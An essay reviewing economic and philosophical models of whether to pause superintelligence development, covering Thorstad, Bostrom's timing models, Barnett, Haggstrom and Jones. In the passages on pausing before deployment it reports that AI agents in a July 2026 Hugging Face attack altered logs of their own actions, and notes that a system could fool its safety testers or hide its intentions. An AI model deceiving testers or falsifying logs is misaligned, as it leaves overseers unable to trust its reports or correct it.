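The whole future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by an amount *f* without changing later risks is worth *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century. If the risk is 20% a century, a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 centuries, or five years. Bostrom's figure for the same cut was more than 10 million years. Thorstad's is so much smaller because in the model, people who survive this century would probably die out within a few more. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes that people often use pessimism to argue for reducing existential risk, but Thorstad shows that pessimism about every century weakens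 that argument.

His model still allows a substantial halt. A halt that reduced this century's risk from 20% to 10% would be worth fifty years of human life, so it could justify a delay of about fifty years even if the years of delay were worth nothing. The model does rule out accepting an enormous delay for a tiny gain in safety.

Thorstad also considers a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but falls sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table gives his results, in centuries of human life, for an action that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

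| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk has astronomical value only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. He argues that greater wisdom is too vague a hope, and that settling other planets would protect against asteroids much better than against hostile AI, since a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a machine that controlled the Earth. Even if the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth only 4.5 centuries if the risk in later centuries stays at 20%.

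However, Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most for this debate, which is that AI itself would end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. If a safe superintelligence would protect people from later disasters, its arrival could be a single dangerous step followed by a long safe period, and Bostrom's conclusion would largely hold. Supporters of a permanent ban can't use this reply to Thorstad, because the ban would rule out the superintelligence that was supposed to provide the protection.

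*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Even a 1% chance of surviving that long makes the expected future at least 10 million years long. To be worthwhile, a fifty-year halt would then have to cut the risk by about one part in 200,000, which is a hundred times the earlier figure but still very little. Thorstad's model therefore undermines Bostrom's conclusion only for someone almost certain that the risk will stay high. A reader may reasonably object to letting a 1% possibility settle the matter, but that is an objection to relying on expected value in such cases.

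### Do possible people count?

Nearly all the value in Bostrom's calculation belongs to people who do not exist yet. On the person-affecting view, nobody is harmed if they never exist, so a billion-year future adds almost nothing to the case for a halt. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody now alive will benefit from settling the galaxies, extinction is bad because each living person would lose perhaps forty years of life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth about five months per person, which is valuable but could not justify a delay of millions of years.

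He added that some people already alive might live vastly longer if technology advanced quickly enough. Someone who holds the person-affecting view must then weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before that technology arrives. His later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that on this view even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

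A halt can appeal to those who care only about people alive today, if they are pessimistic enough. A forum commenter with the username "random developer" expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence eventually but still supports a halt because, if everyone is going to die, a ten-year delay gives eight billion people a total of 80 billion more years of life. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the expected gain from a ten-year delay falls to 4 billion years of life, and in the other 95% of cases everyone waits ten years longer for the benefits of superintelligence.

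### Would a halt make superintelligence safer?

Apart from that last argument, the case for a halt depends on the risk being lower when the halt ends. Some of the best reasons to doubt this come from supporters of a halt. MIRI does not expect even a well-funded crash programme to solve the problem. It argues that too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and that many people have an incentive to oversell their own proposals. It thinks the work could take several generations of researchers.

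Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a ban probably could not stop AI research completely. They expect people studying existing systems to learn how to build much more efficient AI well before they learn how to make it safe. Dangerous systems would then need less computing power, and the ban would become harder to enforce each year. This is why they hope that more intelligent humans could solve the safety problem. But this plan depends on a second unproven technology, and any children born with enhanced intelligence would need two decades or more to grow up and train as researchers.

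Another forum commenter, to whom random developer was replying, thinks the value of a pause depends on whether safety work on one AI model transfers to the next. If it does, researchers could use a halt to study existing models and apply what they learn to later ones. But transfer would also make step-by-step development less dangerous, because developers would learn from each model how to control its successor. Evidence that a halt would be productive is therefore also evidence that it is less necessary. A halt would be most useful if the lessons carry over but researchers need more time to learn them than competition between companies allows.

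Other dangers would continue during a halt. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other threats besides AI carry a 0.02% chance of extinction each year, and that a safe superintelligence would have prevented them. A fifty-year halt would then add about one percentage point of risk, which is 200,000 times the reduction in risk needed to make up for the lost years in Bostrom's billion-year future. Someone who believes that a halt would reduce the risk from AI from 90% to 10% should readily accept that added risk, but someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% should not, because even a halt that removed the AI risk entirely would only offset the risk it added.

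## What would delay cost people alive today?

People who die during a halt lose whatever a safe superintelligence could have given them. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, circulated in February 2026, tries to measure that loss. It counts only people who are already alive, and on that basis finds that long delays are rarely worthwhile. His earlier *Astronomical Waste* counted all possible future people and found that even an enormous delay could be worth a small gain in safety.

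About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, so each day of delay could deprive many people of a much longer life. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, but Bostrom replies that everyone alive today would eventually die without it too.

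He therefore rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, since someone who refuses to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and those risks add up. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The best time to operate depends on how fast the disease is advancing and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

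Waiting has a downside, as Bostrom's heart surgery analogy implies, but the analogy exaggerates the urgency. His patient has only months to live, while the average person alive today has about forty years. Heart surgeons also know how often bypass operations succeed, and no one has a comparable record for superintelligence.

### How much risk would a longer life justify?

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when

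(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were twice as good.

The 97% figure is the risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, and Bostrom has since said that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today average out to 42 years, but few people would swap an ordinary life for that gamble.

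The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. This reading is consistent with a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which suggests interpreting the risk as the expected share of the population that dies. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues should think the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors.

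In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter called cousin_it objected that the paper's model leaves out fates worse than death. For example, superintelligence might obey a few powerful people who keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes could change the result a great deal. If failure were as bad as success is good, launching would be worthwhile only when the risk of failure was below 49%.

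### When does waiting pay?

A government could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. Bostrom's second model weighs the safety gained by waiting against the deaths that occur in the meantime. It uses four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the hazard rate before the launch, meaning each person's chance of dying per year.
- *m*₁ is the lower hazard rate after a successful launch, so life expectancy from then on is 1/*m*₁ years.
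- *p* is the risk that a launch at a given moment would kill everyone.
- *k* is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, so that after *t* years a starting risk of *p*₀ has fallen to *p*₀e^(−*kt*).

Suppose people wait for a short time d*t*. They live through that time, which is worth d*t* years. The launch risk falls by *kp* d*t*, and avoiding the catastrophe would be worth 1/*m*₁ years of life. But each person also has a chance *m*₀ d*t* of dying before the launch and missing an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. Waiting therefore pays as long as

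1 + *kp*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

People should wait until the risk has fallen to the value on the right, and then launch. If the risk starts above that value, the best wait is

*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Appendix A of Bostrom's paper uses the same formula, with *r* in place of *k*. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. With those figures, a starting risk of 50% gives the following results.

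| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Fall in risk over a year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None, launch now |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | About 9.5 years |
| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | About 3 years |

When *k* is 0.01, a year of waiting lowers the risk only from 50% to 49.5%, while 2.5% of people die. When *k* is 0.1, waiting raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. When *k* is 1, researchers remove nearly all the risk within three years, so waiting longer would gain little.

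Very slow and very fast progress therefore both shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is at most about 9.6 years, when *k* is about 0.08. Much longer waits require a higher starting risk. At 99%, the best wait is 35.5 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, and the best choice is never to launch if there is no progress.

These results depend on a death rate that is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.8% of eight billion people, a third of the 2.5% that Bostrom uses. He gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whether they are a child or 90 years old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the risk below which it is best to launch falls from 69% to about 40% when *k* is 0.01, so someone facing a 50% risk should wait. When *k* is 0.1, the best wait rises from 9.5 years to about 20. The death rate among people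 now alive would increase as they aged, so the true answer lies between the results for the two death rates.

### How sensitive are the results?

Another commenter called the 1,400 years arbitrary and guessed that people would live far longer. A longer life would make little difference to the best time to launch. Even if people never died after a successful launch, it would be best to launch when the risk fell to 20% rather than 19.4%, when *k* is 0.1. Whether superintelligence would stop ageing at all matters much more. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait starting from a 50% risk would roughly double to 20 years.

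Bostrom also considers people who care less about benefits the further off they are, which economists call pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit in the simplest model then drops from 97% to 44%. Many people think it irrational to care less about a year of life merely because it comes later, but anyone who discounts this way should accept much less risk.

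The table shows how the best wait changes as Bostrom adds assumptions, starting from a 50% risk. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
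| Moderate risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

If life after the launch would be better, the optimal wait is shorter, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and *k* at 0.1, waiting is best whenever the risk is above about 35%, however good life might become. This is because a better future increases both what people lose through delay and what they lose if the launch goes wrong.

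Risk aversion is a reason to wait longer before launching. Bostrom draws on studies of how people value extra years of life and sets gamma, the measure of risk aversion, at 0.26, which makes a life 35 times as long worth only about 14 times as much. If safety improves by 10% a year from a starting risk of 50%, a planner with this level of risk aversion would still launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. The studies concerned lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence of how people would value centuries. Someone who would value even an endless life at no more than twice their present prospects should refuse any immediate launch with a risk above 50%.

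People's interests in the launch date also conflict, which averages don't show. Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the risk starts at 50%. In the basic model, a person with a life expectancy of 8 years does best with an immediate launch, while a person with 60 years left does best with a 13-year wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving priority to the worst-off would therefore shorten the delay.

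That conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who has reached about seventy has already had a full life, and the young deserve priority because they might not get one. This view favours a longer wait. Bostrom thinks people find it attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

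Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful to people alive today. One commenter criticised Bostrom for not estimating how likely such progress is over the next few decades. Replying to a different comment, Bostrom wrote that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but that progress so far has been slow. In the paper, he imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

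### Why pause just before deployment?

The models so far assume that someone could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom next divides the wait into the years before a sufficiently capable system exists and any pause between building that system and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers could study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

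In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before the system exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it is 39% by the time the system exists, and the best pause lasts 1.3 years and cuts it to 20%.

If the planner could also speed up the first stage, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed, and the risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%.

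Under that plan, the launch would happen in 1.3 years instead of 6.3, and people would accept six more percentage points of risk to get it five years sooner.

The short pause follows largely from the rates of safety progress Bostrom chose. Many of his recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. He gives plausible reasons for expecting a burst of progress but no measurements of its size. If studying the finished system taught researchers little, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

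The strategy also assumes that a finished system is safe to keep and study. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under test, and OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack. Bostrom calculates that if the death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% would shorten from 9.4 months to 3.6 in the same scenario. But that calculation covers only dangers that a launch would end. If the danger came from the system under study, people would have a reason to stop before building it.

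In a further model, Bostrom adds safety tests. The planner does not know the starting risk, which could be from 1% to 99%. The planner runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk.

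The tests in this model are crude, but a dangerous system cannot learn to pass them, whereas a real one might. The agents in the Hugging Face attack altered logs of their own actions, and a system that could fool its testers would look safe even when it was very dangerous. Bostrom notes that decision-makers must also be willing to act on the results.

### Could a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology in general, with AI the only exception. Barnett replies that simple growth models predict economic growth rates would rise at least tenfold once AI can replace human labour. He argues that AI would then produce most new technology and most improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be like stopping technology in general.

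The comparison with electricity shows why a long pause could cause large losses, but electricity never threatened to kill everyone. Barnett answers that new technologies have always destroyed what some people regarded as the world, as farming did for many hunter-gatherers. He adds that AI systems could carry on much of what is valuable even if humans did not. This second reply cannot support Bostrom's argument, which counts only people now alive, because those people would be dead. A pause would also leave existing AI in use, so growth would not stop immediately.

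Barnett's worry about an indefinite pause is more persuasive. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He pointed to Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a plan to close every reactor. Some moratoriums end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s. But Barnett doubted anyone could prove an advanced AI safe, since it might hide its intentions, so a pause that required proof could last for decades. He was less sure about a brief pause, and sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and to licences for powerful systems.

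Bostrom describes how a pause could also drag on if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, and so preferred to wait. By the agreed date, a new group with the same preference could have replaced them.

In the timing model, with a 50% starting risk and *k* at 0.1, a 9.5-year wait raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. If the pause became permanent, people would get only their original 40 years, so a 23% chance of that would cancel the whole gain from waiting. Barnett's range does not measure this chance, because it includes long pauses that eventually end. Still, anyone who uses Bostrom's model to defend a pause needs a credible way to end it.

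Bostrom writes that a pause could also backfire by moving AI work to military programmes or less careful countries, or by coming so early that people refuse a later pause when it would do more good. He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it would end when a competitor caught up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

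A heart patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of the launch of an AI that might kill everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom's calculations do not show that people would accept the risk either.

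In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly objected that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's wishes and lets a social planner schedule the operation. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation cannot justify a company in launching superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

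Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause". The paper makes a striking case for speed, but Bostrom can tell critics that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom does write that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy, and he told Kulveit that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Haggstrom most fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

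Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the moral view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The simplest model does support such gambles whenever the chance of success is above 3%. Bostrom answered that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka agreed that governments do not care about both groups equally, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

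Many people alive today want their children and grandchildren to have good lives. Bostrom finds that this makes little difference, because the young also care about their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an early launch. His answer works for relatives who are already alive, but not for people who want to have grandchildren in the future or want humanity to continue. Extinction would deny them something that a count of their own years of life leaves out.

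Giving even a little weight to people's concern for future generations makes the best wait considerably longer. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for purely self-interested people is eight months. With the sacrifice, it is 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years on average.

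## How much extinction risk could economic growth justify?

Advanced AI might make people much richer as well as healthier, and both count in favour of building it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. His answers range from almost no risk to anything short of certain extinction, depending mainly on how much people would value being far richer than they are now.

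### How long should society run a dangerous AI?

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* a year but has a chance δ of killing everyone each year. After *T* years, society switches the AI off, and both the growth and the danger stop. If humanity survives, it keeps its new standard of living permanently. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, so *T* measures how intensively society uses the AI rather than for how long.

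Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being, or utility, of a person who consumes *c* a year, and let death count as zero. Society should choose *T* to maximise

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)),

which is the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of the survivors. Another year of AI adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also costs δ × *u*(*c*), the expected loss from extinction. Society should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

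*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. A typical estimate of the value of a 40-year-old American's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 remaining years, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose that each year of AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% and carries an extinction risk of δ = 1%. If a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. Society should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then cancels the gain. If δ is 2%, the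 risk is equivalent to a 12% loss from the start, so society should never switch the AI on.

The time *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on gamma, which measures risk aversion. The table shows Jones's results when *g* is 10% and δ is 1%.

| Gamma | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
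| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A society with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

Even with logarithmic utility, the gamble is only slightly better than leaving the AI off. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if people survive, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected utility is only 6.7. Stopping the AI after 20 years would achieve almost four-fifths of that gain in expected utility, with an 18% risk of extinction.

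The results are also sensitive to the value of life. In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) puts American consumption at $56,000 a person instead of $40,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With that value and logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for about five years even when δ is 2%, and accept a 10% chance of extinction. When δ is 1%, it should run the AI for 55 years and accept a 43% chance.

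Jones made up both values of δ and chose 10% growth as an assumption favorable to AI. If the value of a year of life is 6 and δ is 1%, growth has to exceed 6% a year to justify starting at all. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do will delay the large economic gains, while someone misusing AI could do great damage early by exploiting a single weak point, such as the financial system. In that case, *g* would be low and δ high in the first years, when society has to decide whether to start.

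### Why does risk aversion matter so much?

Gamma describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. For an even chance of doubling their consumption, a person with a gamma of 1 would risk losing at most half of it, a person with a gamma of 2 at most a third, and a person with a gamma of 3 at most about a quarter. Bostrom's gamma of 0.26 applied to extra years of life rather than to consumption, so it is not comparable with these values.

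If *c* is measured as a multiple of today's average American consumption, the value of a year of life is

- 6 + ln *c* when gamma is 1,
- 7*c* − 1 when gamma is 2,
- 6.5*c*² − 0.5 when gamma is 3.

All three formulas give 6 when *c* is 1. To reach 10, *c* must rise to about 55 in the first, 1.57 in the second and 1.27 in the third. In a society with a higher gamma, *c* therefore has to rise much less before life becomes too valuable to gamble.

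Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use 1.5 as a central estimate of gamma from macroeconomics. In Jones's model, that value gives an eight-year run and an 8% risk of extinction. The standard estimates weigh against the one-in-three gamble, but they come from choices people make at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how people would value a 55-fold rise.

### Would infinite wealth be worth the risk?

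A singularity in the economic sense would raise consumption without limit. Jones uses a second model to calculate the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI would still raise expected welfare. In this model, society must either adopt AI now, facing a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately.

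If gamma is 1 or less, a singularity would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. This is because utility has no upper limit at those values, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a gamma above 1.

When gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With a gamma of 2, for example, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. If living standards would otherwise stay as they are, infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most one-seventh, or 14%. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling. In Jones's calculation, it provides half the benefit of infinite consumption, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

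The assumption that well-being has a fixed ceiling may be wrong. A very rich person a thousand years ago could not buy antibiotics or a phone, so the best possible life has improved since then. A singularity would presumably create new goods too. Jones's low limits would be too strict if those goods raised the ceiling or, as the table shows, if AI let people live longer.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
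|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk far more than moving from 10% growth to infinite wealth does. Extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not lose its value in the same way. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change people's chance of being alive. Bostrom's life-expectancy model relies on the same comparison.

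Longer life alone would justify an extinction risk of up to about 25%. Jones's planner discounts the future at 1% a year before allowing for deaths, and a 1% death rate brings the total to 2%. At that rate, a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its annual amount. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5% and raises the multiple to about 67. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 50/67.

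AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave median estimates of 5% and 10% for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If gamma is 2 and AI brings wealth without longer life, a singularity would justify a 5% risk but not a 10% risk. If gamma is 1.5, Jones's formula raises the limit to 17%, so a singularity would justify either risk. If AI also halves the death rate, either risk is justified at every gamma in the table. But if ordinary medicine would halve the death rate anyway, that benefit can't be attributed to AI, and the limit for a gamma of 2 falls back to about 6%.

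Jones compares adopting AI now only with never adopting it, which also exaggerates the case for accepting a large risk. Suppose a ten-year wait would make the same AI completely safe. With a gamma of 2, an immediate singularity and a halved death rate, waiting would then be better than accepting any risk above about 6%, compared with 30% when the only alternative is never adopting AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can't reduce the risk any further, and to apply calculations like his only then.

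### Does caring about future generations change the answer?

In Jones's first model, the number of future people doesn't affect how much extinction risk growth could justify, because having more of them increases the permanent gain from growth and the loss of life from extinction in the same proportion. His second model includes people born later but gives less weight to well-being the further in the future it occurs.

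Giving later generations more weight makes a singularity less attractive if AI does not lengthen life. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a gamma of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a gamma of 3. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the total discount rate does, because extinction would destroy an unlimited future, while even infinite wealth would add only a finite amount of well-being each year.

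If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses, and society should accept a risk of about 91%. The size of this number depends on the odd assumption that births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner who gives every generation equal weight would then accept a risk of up to 50%. That is still very high, but it again assumes there is no safer way to get the longer lives later.

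Jones, like Bostrom, counts extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, but he concedes that treating it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

### What if the economy would grow anyway?

In Jones's first model, growth stops once society switches off the AI. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists (EAs), Tom Houlden (2024) instead let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spread the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. This reduced the total risk of extinction from about 31% to 14%.

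With a gamma of 2 or 3, the same change means society should never switch on the AI, at any discount rate up to 7%. AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that would have improved even without AI. The 4% and 2% risks that look acceptable in Jones's first table therefore depend on the unrealistic assumption of no growth without AI.

Houlden also tested a six-month pause before an AI that would bring 30% growth at a 1% annual risk. He assumed that safety work during the pause would cut the annual risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Of the cases he tried, the pause was worthwhile only when gamma was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. At best, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In most of the other cases it lowered that value, because it delayed the gains from rapid growth.

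Houlden then let society choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. His original results favoured a pause only when safety improved quickly and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he added a correction because his program had sometimes returned an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected results included worthwhile pauses that the first version had missed, so the original table should not count as evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

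Houlden warned against taking his numbers literally. A pause without safety research would probably do little to reduce the risk. His model also leaves out what people might learn about the danger during a pause, which other economic models include explicitly.

### How much should society spend on safety?

A society that decides to build AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones calculates in his 2025 paper that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, avoiding it could justify spending 5% to 10% of income every year until then, provided the money removed the whole risk. This calculation counts only people alive today.

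Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In a 2026 interview with Stanford's business school, he said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies large measures.

The right amount to spend depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. One commenter in the forum discussion *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* made this point, and worried that a sudden large increase in funding could make AI more dangerous by paying for badly planned work. Jones has to assume how effective the spending would be. In his main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money could remove more than half. Under these assumptions,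 his model gives a best budget of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of them.

The 15.8% figure appears to be a mistake. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years would total about 1.6 years of GDP and cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. But Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk, half a percentage point, is worth only 60% of one year's GDP. The January 2025 draft seems to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of a single year. If all ten years of costs count, the first dollar brings only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best budget in this example is zero.

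Safety spending can still be a good investment when the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, the first dollar yields roughly two dollars of benefit, and it breaks even at a 2.4% risk. Valuing future generations would lower that threshold. In the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. The $100,000 calculation supports a high willingness to pay for safety, but how much governments should spend depends on what the money can achieve, for which there is little evidence.

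### Could faster growth make people safer?

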